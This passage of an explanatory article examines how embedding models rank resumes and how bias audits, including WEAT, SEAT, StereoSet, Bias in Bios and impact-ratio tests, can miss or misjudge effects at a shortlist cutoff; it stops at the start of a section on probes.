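# Bias audits of embedding-based resume ranking and what they miss

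## How embedding models rank resumes and what counts as bias

Employers who receive hundreds of applications for one opening often use software to determine which ones a recruiter sees first. One design for this software uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a language model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An embedding ranker converts the job description and each resume into vectors, then orders the resumes by how close their vectors are to the job description's. Nobody has to write rules about degrees or years of experience, and the model can be a ready-made one that another company built for general document search.

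A bias audit tests whether a resume-ranking system treats people differently because of their sex, ethnicity or another protected trait, or gives one group worse results than another. Researchers run these tests on public models, and New York City requires them for some hiring tools. The methods differ so much that the same ranker can pass one audit and fail another. Much of the disagreement comes from how the ranking works and what each auditor means by bias.

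### One resume from upload to shortlist

When an accountant uploads a two-page PDF resume, software first parses it by extracting the text, which it may also reorganise. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe such a pipeline in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A large language model condenses each resume into an English text with fields for role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains, but no field for a name.

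Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated a simpler design. They put the candidate's name at the top of the resume and gave the embedding model the running text, cutting it off after 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save computation. A name can change a score only if it reaches the embedding model or affects a summary that another model writes beforehand, so a result from one design may not hold for the other.

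Next, the embedding model converts the accountant's text into a vector, typically several hundred or thousand numbers, and does the same for the job description. Some systems add text to the job description first. Wilson and Caliskan added an instruction, such as "Given a job description, retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements", and averaged the scores over ten wordings of it. In *CONFIT V2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a chat model write a hypothetical suitable resume for each job and attached it to the job description, because job posts and resumes differ greatly in format and content.

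The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a measure of closeness that depends on the angle between them:

similarity(r, d) = (r · d) / (|r| × |d|)

Here r is the resume's vector and d the job description's. To get r · d, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. The length |r| is the square root of the sum of the squares of r's numbers. With vectors of only three numbers the whole calculation fits on a napkin:

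- The job description is d = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
- The accountant's resume is r = (1, 2, 2), also of length 3. The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.889.
- Another applicant's resume is (0, 3, 4), of length 5. The products add up to 0 + 3 + 8 = 11, so the similarity is 11 / (5 × 3) = 0.733.

The accountant ranks higher. Doubling every number in a resume's vector would leave its score unchanged, since only the direction counts.

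Finally, the software sorts the resumes by score and applies a shortlist cutoff, the rank or percentage (such as top 5 or top 10%) that candidates must reach to go on to the next stage. The whole process takes little computation. Yu and colleagues note that the predecessor of their system could rank thousands of resumes in milliseconds, whereas a chat model has to generate its assessment of each resume token by token.

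### Why a name can move the score

Off-the-shelf embedding models usually go through two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of general text, often by predicting the next token. In contrastive training, it learns to place matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, closer together and texts that don't match farther apart. E5-mistral-7b-instruct, one of the models Wilson and Caliskan tested, began as Mistral-7B, a next-token predictor, and then went through contrastive training on a mixture of natural and machine-written examples.

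Yu and colleagues give the quantity that this training minimises, here in simplified notation:

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities of the non-matching pairs. If the matching pair scores 0.8 and two non-matching pairs score 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.92. If an adjustment to the model raises the matching pair's score to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.5 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.77, and training keeps the adjustment.

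That formula has no separate term for qualifications. The model encodes the whole text as one vector, so the name, the rowing club and the bookkeeping certificate all contribute to it. From general text, the model learns to associate each of these with the words that appear near it, and some first names appear more often than others near particular professions, countries or sports. Contrastive training then reinforces whatever helps the model pair texts correctly. Names are very useful for this in ordinary document search, where a question about Marie Curie should match a page about Marie Curie. The model remains sensitive to names when it is used to rank resumes, where they should not affect the result.

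In the three-number example, suppose a different first name at the top of the accountant's resume changes its vector from (1, 2, 2) to (1, 2, 2.1). The similarity rises from 0.889 to 0.891, even though the qualifications are identical and no programmer wrote a rule about names. A hobby, a college or the writing style can also change the score. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) points out that embedding models may infer gender from word choice and linguistic patterns.

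### Systems trained on past hiring decisions

Other systems learn from an employer's own records of who got an interview or a job. The best-known example, a tool that Amazon built and abandoned in 2017, gave lower scores to women's resumes. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) attributes this to the scarcity of women in the training data. The tool had no gender field, but it could infer gender from the names of single-sex colleges, and it learned to lower the scores of resumes containing the word "women's".

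Amazon's tool is still the first case that writers on hiring software cite, but it is a slightly misleading example for embedding rankers because it learned from a record of past applicants. An off-the-shelf embedding model has no such record, so an auditor who finds a bias in it has to look for the cause in the general text and contrastive pairs used to train it.

The two families overlap. Yu and colleagues took public embedding models and trained them further on pairs of jobs and resumes from a hiring company's files, which recorded whether the candidate had been accepted for an interview. E5-base, a small public model, placed 46% of the suitable resumes in the top 100 for a job before this training and 84% after it. A larger commercial model from OpenAI reached 75% without such training. A vendor that wants accuracy therefore has an incentive to train on past decisions, and the model can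 pick up recruiters' old preferences from them. The ManpowerGroup pipeline also uses an embedding model trained further on job–resume pairs. How much such a model reflects anyone's past behaviour depends on how its makers chose the pairs.

### Small differences at the cutoff

Even a shift of 0.002 in a resume's score can change who gets an interview. The table below shows five made-up candidates for a job where the top three get one. In the right-hand columns, the only change to the resumes is candidate D's name, which changes D's score by 0.002.

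| Candidate | Similarity | Rank | Similarity after the change | Rank after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.847 | 1 | 0.847 | 1 |
| B | 0.842 | 2 | 0.842 | 2 |
| C | 0.839 | 3 | 0.839 | 4 |
| D | 0.838 | 4 | 0.840 | 3 |
| E | 0.821 | 5 | 0.821 | 5 |

D now gets the interview instead of C, although C's resume and score have not changed. The same 0.002 change would have made no difference to A or E, because a change that small matters only near the cutoff. An auditor who averaged the change in score across the five candidates would report 0.0004 and probably not investigate further.

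Wilson and Caliskan found that real scores are close together. They used more than 500 resumes and more than 500 job descriptions, and resumes from the same occupation as the job description scored only 0.0437 higher on average than resumes from other occupations. A difference of 0.002 is about a twentieth of that gap. The scores of two competent accountants would presumably differ by less than the gap between occupations.

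Differences in the third decimal place of a score are also unlikely to reflect merit. When Yu and colleagues examined the mistakes of their own specially trained system, they attributed 43% to reasons that nobody could identify from the resume and job description alone. In another 33%, the candidate met every listed requirement but was weaker than the competition. A ranker has the least information to go on in such close calls, so an irrelevant detail can most easily decide the order.

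### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the intention. The concept of adverse impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones.

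Measuring adverse impact starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are advanced. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. In an example from Mujtaba and Mahapatra, an employer hires 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 30 / 60 = 0.5, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

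The ratio is unstable when the shortlist is small. If 100 men and 100 women apply for 20 places and the ranker picks 12 men and 8 women, the ratio is 8 / 12 = 0.67. Swapping one man near the cutoff for one woman raises it to 9 / 11 = 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold, and a change in the third decimal place of one resume's score could cause that swap.

A low ratio can support a discrimination claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, but it does not decide the case. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. Even the first step is hard with an embedding ranker, because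 the disparity might come from the model, the cutoff, the wording of the job description or the mix of people who applied.

The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, cited the guidelines in its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI selection tools, *Title VII and AI* (2023). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026, acknowledges that the guidelines are still in effect but calls them unconstitutional on the ground that they push employers towards decisions based on race. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, and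 the EEOC plans to rescind them. The law firm Ogletree notes that the EEOC's plan does not change existing law. Congress wrote liability for adverse impact into Title VII itself in 1991, and that statute remains in force. The impact ratio will still be a useful measure even if the threshold is changed or dropped.

A ranker that gives lower scores to resumes with certain names does not fit disparate treatment or disparate impact very well. It is hard to call this disparate treatment because nobody intended it. But two people with identical qualifications receive different scores because of their names, which looks much more like unequal treatment than a diploma requirement does.

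### Three questions that audits often merge

Much of the confusion about biased embeddings comes from treating three questions as one:

1. Does the embedding contain demographic information?
2. Does that information change the ranking?
3. Do real groups end up with different outcomes?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Suppose the third number in a vector encodes only gender. One candidate's resume is (4, 3, 1), and the same resume with a name of the other gender is (4, 3, −1), so anyone can read the gender from the third number without error. If the job description is (3, 4, 0), both resumes get the same score, 0.941, and changing the name doesn't change the ranking even though the embedding encodes gender.

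If the job description changes to (3, 4, 0.1), perhaps because its wording leans slightly towards one gender, the scores become 0.945 and 0.937. That gap is four times as wide as the one that kept candidate C from getting an interview. The effect of demographic information therefore depends on the job description as well as the model, and a test of resumes alone cannot show whether the ranking changes. Wilson and Caliskan then tested this directly by swapping names, and found that rankings changed.

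Measured bias also depends on which resumes are ranked together. Yashwant and colleagues rank each version of the resumes only against others of the same version, so candidates with the same demographic signal compete among themselves. If a signal lowered every candidate's score by exactly 0.002, the order within each version would stay the same, and a rank-based measure would miss the change. In a mixed pool, which is what an employer has, that penalty could decide who makes the shortlist. Yashwant and colleagues also measure changes in the score itself, which would detect the penalty.

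A ranker might ignore names completely and still shortlist women at a lower rate than men, because the women who applied had more career breaks or described the same work in words less similar to the job description's. Swapping names would not change the ranking, but the impact ratio could still fall below 0.8. A ranker may also penalise a group's names while that group's applicants are, on average, qualified enough to keep their selection rate high. The employer could then have a good impact ratio and still be turning away some applicants because of their names.

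### How common these rankers are, and what vendors disclose

Nobody has published a reliable count of employers that rank resumes by embeddings, and the available figures measure something broader. Wilson and Caliskan cite an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use some kind of AI assistance in hiring, which could range from a scheduling assistant to a fully automatic screen. Mujtaba and Mahapatra report that 88% of organisations worldwide used some form of AI in recruitment as of 2019, and also that a 2024 survey found one recruiter in four using AI. Both figures can be true only because the surveys had different respondents and questions. Their breakdown of the 2019 figure lists chatbots for candidates, searches of social media and recommendations for training, but not resume ranking.

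The evidence that companies use the technique is better than the evidence of how widely they use it. Yashwant and colleagues write that language-model encoders, which produce embeddings, now form the core of many matching systems. They are in a position to know something about this, but they give no numbers and are presenting a product-like method for auditing such systems. *CONFIT V2* comes partly from researchers at Intellipro Group, a hiring company, and its models were trained on real recruiting records.

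Vendors disclose little about their tools. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that they knew of no external audit of an AI resume screening tool for racial or gender bias, and that most such tools were proprietary and closed to outside review. They also summarise earlier studies of vendors' public statements, which found that most vendors did not say explicitly whether their models complied with anti-discrimination law. One vendor cooperated with researchers on an audit that found no adverse impact, but the audit relied on assumptions that make the result hard to extend to other systems.

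An outsider therefore usually cannot learn which embedding model a product contains, whether the vendor trained it further on past decisions, or whether its input includes names. Researchers instead take public embedding models and build the rest of the pipeline themselves. They have full control over every resume and score, but the ranker they test may differ in any of those respects from the ones used on real applicants.

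## Tests of stereotyped associations inside an embedding model

The quickest way to test a public embedding model for bias is an association test, which measures whether the model places words or sentences about one group closer to certain concepts than those about another group. The test requires only a few word lists and some arithmetic, with no resumes. A positive result shows that the embedding contains demographic information. It is much harder to infer whether that information would change a ranking of resumes, and researchers disagree about how well an association test can predict this.

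### The Word Embedding Association Test

Most later tests descend from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT, adapting it from the Implicit Association Test in psychology. In that test, people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can, and they are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Psychologists treat the difference in reaction time as a measure of association. Embeddings have no reaction times, so WEAT uses cosine similarity instead.

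WEAT needs four word lists. Two contain target words, such as stereotypically male jobs (X) and stereotypically female jobs (Y), and two contain attribute words, such as male terms (A) and female terms (B). Single words would be too noisy because many have several meanings, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan explained in an early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016).

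The first step is to calculate, for each target word w, how much closer it lies to one attribute list than to the other:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

Take some invented similarities. "Engineer" has a cosine of 0.44 with "he", 0.40 with "man", 0.37 with "she" and 0.35 with "woman". The two means are 0.42 and 0.36, so s is 0.06. Five more jobs complete the lists:

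| Target word | List | Mean cosine with male terms | Mean cosine with female terms | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| mechanic | X | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| captain | X | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| nurse | Y | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| receptionist | Y | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| librarian | Y | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.02 |

The effect size d compares the two target lists:

d = (mean s in X − mean s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

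Here the means are 0.06 and −0.06, and the standard deviation is 0.068, so d = 0.12 / 0.068 = 1.76, out of a maximum of 2.

The next step is a permutation test, which checks whether chance could have produced the result. The tester splits the six jobs into two lists of three in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. Of the 20 splits, only the original gives a difference this large, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. With eight words per list there are 12,870 splits, so p can be much lower.

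The effect size d does not measure how large the cosine differences are. If every s in the table were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.76. A "large" effect can therefore rest on cosine differences in the third decimal place, though these might still matter at a shortlist cutoff. The p-value is also based on a sample of words, rather than a sample of people as in a psychology study.

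Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and reproduced every human association they tested. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50), and male names were closer than female names to career words as opposed to family words (d = 1.81). European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.50 for names from a well-known experiment with fictitious resumes).

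The early draft treats closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for an invitation to interview, but no embedding ranker works that way. The list of 25 pleasant words includes "caress", "rainbow" and "vacation", and perhaps only "diploma" and "honest" would appear in a job description.

Some of the associations WEAT detects reflect actual employment patterns. For 50 US occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the share of women working in it. A model can therefore score high on WEAT just by having learned who does which job. The association can still be harmful in hiring, since the share of women among nurses is no reason to rank a male nurse lower. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

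### From words to sentences

GloVe stores one fixed vector per word, but the models in today's rankers encode whole texts. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to such models with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into bland templates ("This is Katie.", "Adam is there.") and applies WEAT's formulas to the sentence vectors.

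On the test of names against career and family, averaged GloVe vectors scored 1.74, while BERT, then Google's leading language model, scored 0.08. May and colleagues warned against reading the newer models' much lower scores as progress, because some of the results made no sense as measurements of bias. A model should associate men with mathematics over art about as strongly as with science over art. For BERT, the mathematics test had a p-value of 0.00001 and the science test 0.14. For OpenAI's first GPT model, the values were 0.89 and 0.0001. Either the word lists didn't form coherent concepts for these models, or cosine similarity was the wrong measure for them.

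Context also made a large difference. May and colleagues tested whether BERT associated women's names less than men's with competence. The effect size was −0.81 for the names alone, which is the reverse of the stereotype, 0.39 in bland sentences, and 1.17 in sentences that described the person as an engineer. Only the last was significant, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run. This matters for resumes, which surround a name with hundreds of words about engineering, nursing or accounts. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence, so a reassuring score from such a test does not show an employer that the model is unbiased.

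*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) replaced the templates with sentences that crowdworkers wrote. Each of the 16,995 items has a context and three possible continuations: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Five other workers checked each item, and it stayed in the set if at least three agreed on the labels.

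StereoSet yields two basic scores. The language modelling score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and ideally it is 100. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and ideally it is 50. The unrelated option is included because a model that chose at random would have a perfect stereotype score but a poor language modelling score. Nadeem and colleagues designed StereoSet for models that estimate how likely a text is. An embedding model doesn't do this, so testers compare the cosine between the context and each option instead.

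### Biographies and the occupations behind them

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to hiring. The researchers collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from professors to rappers. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from the pronouns.

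Their measure is the gap in true positive rates, the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which used only which words occurred, identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, that is 606 of 854 men and 80 of 146 women, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would find a pool that was 11.6% female. Across occupations, the fewer women there were in a job, the worse the classifiers were at identifying them.

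De-Arteaga and colleagues also swapped the pronouns and other gender words and removed first names. This changed the predicted occupation for 12.2% of biographies when the classifier used averaged word embeddings, and for about 5% with two other designs. Redaction narrowed the gaps without much loss of accuracy, but some large gaps remained, and they still followed the gender balance of the occupation. (Probes for gender, a separate kind of test, could still guess the person's gender from the redacted text better than chance.)

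Unlike WEAT, this procedure measures errors in a decision about people, though the decision is a classification, not a ranking. The classifiers learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies in which most surgeons were men, so part of the gap may come from that training and not from the embedding. An off-the-shelf embedding ranker doesn't include this classifier training.

### Commercial models, then and now

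Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, were among the first to compare the models that businesses were buying. They tested nine models, from OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere and others, on nearly 60 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted its similarity to "man" from its similarity to "woman", and its similarity to "boy" from its similarity to "girl". A positive difference means the model associates the occupation more strongly with the female word.

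The models generally associated "nurse", "nanny" and "housekeeper" with women, and "captain", "manager" and "boss" with men. Their other associations had little in common. Meta's Llama 2 associated every occupation with women, including construction worker. OpenAI's model placed "CEO" closer to the female terms. Cohere's placed "accountant" and "lawyer" closer to "girl" than to "boy", but closer to "man" than to "woman", so the result for either occupation depended on which pair of words the tester chose.

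The choice of models probably explains some of this oddity. Llama 2 and BERT are general language models that were not trained to place similar texts close together. The model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was the Chinese-language version, which may be why "sheriff" was one of the occupations it associated most strongly with women. All nine models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

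Newer models still have gendered associations, and not only for job titles. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured the gender associations of about 100,000 common English words and phrases in 12 models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding. They compared these associations with people's ratings of each term's concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In all 12 models, abstract terms leaned male. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth had an average of 2.83.

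If the link between abstract language and men carries over to resumes, "led strategic transformation" would lean more male than "trained twelve cashiers", whoever wrote it. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan also cite earlier research in which men tended to describe their work more abstractly than women did. But their own study included no resumes, and its average correlation between concreteness and gender association was only −0.17, so concreteness accounts for about 3% of the variation in gender association.

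In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested job advertisements, the text that resumes are ranked against. They ran WEAT on embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, using job titles and job descriptions in place of single words. Some postings used assertive vocabulary ("competitive", "decisive") and others used cooperative vocabulary ("collaborative", "supportive"). The effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45 in the stereotyped direction.

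So a job description can be associated with one gender before it is compared with any resume. But the job titles differed as well as the vocabulary, and "Regional Director" and "Patient Care Coordinator" would probably have produced some association by themselves. Kitahara and Yamaguchi treat the result as indirect support for their main experiments, which used chat models.

### Yadav's audit of six models

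The most careful recent audit, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), also best shows how misleading these measurements can be. Yadav tested six multilingual embedding models on the *Bias in Bios* biographies and on StereoSet. Yadav works for the staffing company Randstad but used none of its data or models.

Two of the six models, LaBSE and E5-base, were off-the-shelf. The other four were base and large versions of E5 that had been fine-tuned, or trained further after their original training. Two were fine-tuned through binary classification, in which a model learns to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents, and two through knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of another model, its teacher.

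For each of the 28 professions, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's. A high average means that the model represents men and women in the same profession similarly, which Yadav counts as less bias.

| Model | Average similarity of men's and women's biographies | Change from E5-base | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.3834 | – | – |
| E5-base | 0.7759 | – | – |
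| E5-base, binary classification | 0.7637 | −0.0122 | 0.218 |
| E5-large, binary classification | 0.7190 | −0.0568 | 0.00006 |
| E5-base, distillation | 0.5994 | −0.1765 | 0.000000007 |
| E5-large, distillation | 0.5847 | −0.1911 | 0.000000007 |

On this measure, distillation made the models much more biased, while training the base model on binary classification made no detectable difference. The two E5-large rows are harder to interpret because Yadav had no untuned E5-large to compare them with, so their changes combine the effects of fine-tuning and model size.

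The p-values in the table come from Yadav's second analysis. The first pooled all the pairs of biographies, up to about 290 million in the largest profession, and treated each pair as a separate observation. It gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of 0.0046 between two models.

It is easy to mistake pairs for independent observations. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, there are a million man-woman pairs but only 2,000 people. A woman with an unusual career appears in 1,000 of those pairs, and the test treats each appearance as independent evidence. Someone who scores 500 resumes against 500 job descriptions and claims 250,000 independent observations makes the same mistake.

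To correct this, Yadav gave each profession one score per model and compared the 28 pairs of scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases and decreases balance. For both distilled models, the p-value was 2/2²⁸, the lowest possible with 28 pairs, which occurs only when all 28 professions' scores change in the same direction.

### Why raw cosines mislead

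So the drop after distillation wasn't sampling noise. It may still have little to do with gender.

A model might represent a man's biography as (10, 1) and a woman's as (10, −1), where the first number is something all biographies share and the second encodes gender. The cosine between them is 99/101 = 0.98. If another model represents the same two people as (2, 1) and (2, −1), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.60. By Yadav's measure the second model is far more biased, yet the gender difference is identical. Only the shared number has changed, and it has little effect on the order of a ranking because every resume has it.

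One remedy is to re-centre the space by subtracting the average vector from each text's vector. In both models this leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the apparent difference in bias disappears. When Yadav re-centred the real models, or removed the directions in which the vectors varied most, the effect of distillation became unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore says that the biography result alone is not conclusive.

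The same geometry rules out comparisons between model families. In many embedding models, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. The cone's width varies between models. Comparing LaBSE's 0.38 with E5-base's 0.78 would make LaBSE the most biased model in the table, but Yadav rightly does not draw that conclusion.

It also undermines the comparison of magnitudes in the 2024 study. Rakivnenko and colleagues reported differences from about −0.02 to 0.02 for Voyage AI's model and from −0.2 to 0.5 for an open model called msmarco-distilbert, and advised businesses that some models were much more biased than others. Some of that contrast may only reflect how widely each model's cosines are spread.

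The effect of a gender gap on a ranking depends on its size relative to the gap between good and bad matches. Suppose one model gives unrelated texts a cosine similarity of 0.75 and good matches 0.85, with a gender gap of 0.01. Another gives them 0.10 and 0.70, with a gender gap of 0.03. The second gender gap is three times as large, but it is only a twentieth of the difference between unrelated texts and good matches, while the first is a tenth. Yadav's biography score comes with no such comparison. Even the average similarity among men's biographies would have helped, because if it fell by as much as the similarity between men's and women's, the model had merely spread all the biographies apart.

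### The StereoSet evidence for distillation

Because the biography result is in doubt, Yadav's argument depends on StereoSet. The score is the context's average similarity to the stereotypical options minus its average similarity to the anti-stereotypical ones. For stereotypes about professions, E5-base scored 0.0018, which was indistinguishable from zero. The distilled base model scored 0.0129 (p = 0.0004) and the distilled large model scored 0.0066 (p = 0.016).

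In other results from the same test, however, the distilled model had the lower stereotype score. On race, E5-base had a significant score of 0.0094, which fell to −0.0004 after distillation. On gender, the base model with binary classification scored 0.0142, slightly more than the distilled model's 0.0132, although only the distilled model's score was significant.

Yadav ran 24 such tests without correcting for their number, so about one should look significant by chance. A standard correction would require p below 0.002, and only the first of the two profession results would pass. The tests also compare each model's result with zero, so they don't directly show whether a distilled model differs from the model it started as.

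Yadav suggests that distillation preserves and compresses subtle demographic patterns from the teacher model. But the distilled base model's teacher was E5-base, which had scored as less biased on both benchmarks' main measures, so imitation alone can't easily explain why the distilled model scored worse. These results are a reason to retest a model after fine-tuning, but weak grounds for avoiding distillation in particular.

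Yadav also reports one result as unverified. In an earlier run without significance tests, a version of LaBSE fine-tuned on a taxonomy of occupations came out best on StereoSet and worst on the biographies. If that holds up, a vendor could make the same model look good or bad by choosing the benchmark.

### Do association scores predict biased decisions?

Yadav did not measure rankings, and neither did most people who have used these tests. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 papers at leading conferences since January of that year that used WEAT or SEAT. They knew of no research confirming that a lower score makes an application fairer, so they tested whether it does.

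The researchers trained word embeddings with two common methods, then made some less stereotyped and others more so. They did this by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or by moving the vectors for particular words closer together or farther apart after training. They built each version into a working system and measured both the embeddings' WEAT score and how unequally the system treated different groups. Some systems did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

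Across hundreds of trained models, the study found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the application. There was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with one of the two embedding methods. Elsewhere there was mostly none, and in some conditions a higher WEAT score went with less bias in the application. The study advised engineers to test applications directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that earlier comparisons had often measured one kind of bias in the embeddings and another in the tasks that used them. For example, one WEAT list covered boys, girls and school subjects, while the coreference test covered doctors and secretaries. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the embeddings and took the WEAT words from the test data itself.

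For coreference, correlations between WEAT and application bias ranged from −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists and from 0.83 to 0.91 with the matched lists. For hate speech, matching barely helped, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33.

The objection is a good one, but it supports WEAT less than it seems to. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings with an expanded version of the same word lists they then measured, which favours a strong correlation, so their result doesn't show that WEAT would sort a set of off-the-shelf models correctly. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system did better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the application.

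In a coreference test, a system reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the outcome depends on two job titles and a pronoun, all of which are on the matched lists. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole tweet, and Katô and Miyao suspect that this is why word associations fail as a predictor for that task. A resume is much longer than a tweet, so on this point the pessimistic result for tweets looks more relevant to resume ranking.

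In another way, an embedding ranker is simpler than either system because it sorts directly by cosine similarity, while both of those put a trained network between the embedding and the decision. An association measured between real resumes and real job descriptions would predict the ranker's behaviour very well. But a tester who measures this is already swapping names and watching the ranking, as Wilson and Caliskan did, and no longer needs the word lists.

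Both studies used embeddings with one fixed vector per word, and neither included a ranking task. The results from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues give an employer good reason not to treat a low WEAT score as evidence that a screening tool is fair, or a high score as evidence that it discriminates. Katô and Miyao show that a test built from the words that drive a decision can be informative. For hiring, building such a test would start with the employer's own resumes and job descriptions.

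### The distance from a word list to a shortlist

The texts in these tests are very short. WEAT uses single words, the fill-in-the-blank items in StereoSet average eight words, and the median biography in *Bias in Bios* has 72 tokens. Wilson and Caliskan used resumes of up to 1,300 tokens. Short tests can't show whether a name has less influence on the vector in a text that long, or whether the surrounding words bring out an association that the name alone does not trigger, as they seemed to with BERT's engineers.

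The word lists leave out applicants with rare names, even though name frequency could affect how a model treats them. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop the African American names that were too rare in GloVe's training text, along with an equal number of European American names. The lists also work poorly in translation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rewrite the Spanish version of WEAT because it had kept names like "Amy", which have upper-class connotations in Spanish, and because nearly all its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine.

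Most of these tests also produce one score per model or per profession. An employer, however, ranks resumes separately for each vacancy, and a gender signal may affect some of those rankings and not others. Kitahara and Yamaguchi did test job descriptions, but they compared them with gender terms, not with resumes.

The tests also have no shortlist cutoff. Suppose two models both score women's resumes 0.001 lower than men's on average, but the first lowers every woman's score by 0.001, while the second lowers one woman in ten by 0.010 and leaves the rest unchanged. If candidates near the cutoff are 0.003 apart, the first model changes nobody's rank there, and the second moves each affected woman down three places.

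## Tests of whether an embedding reveals gender or ethnicity after redaction

Employers often try to prevent biased screening by redacting resumes, which means removing names, pronouns and other explicit demographic details. To find out what demographic information remains, researchers use a probe, a classifier that learns to predict an attribute such as gender from embeddings alone. A probe needs no word lists and works on whole resumes, so it resembles hiring more closely than most association tests do. But it measures only what an embedding contains, and a ranking may not depend on that information.

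### How a probe works

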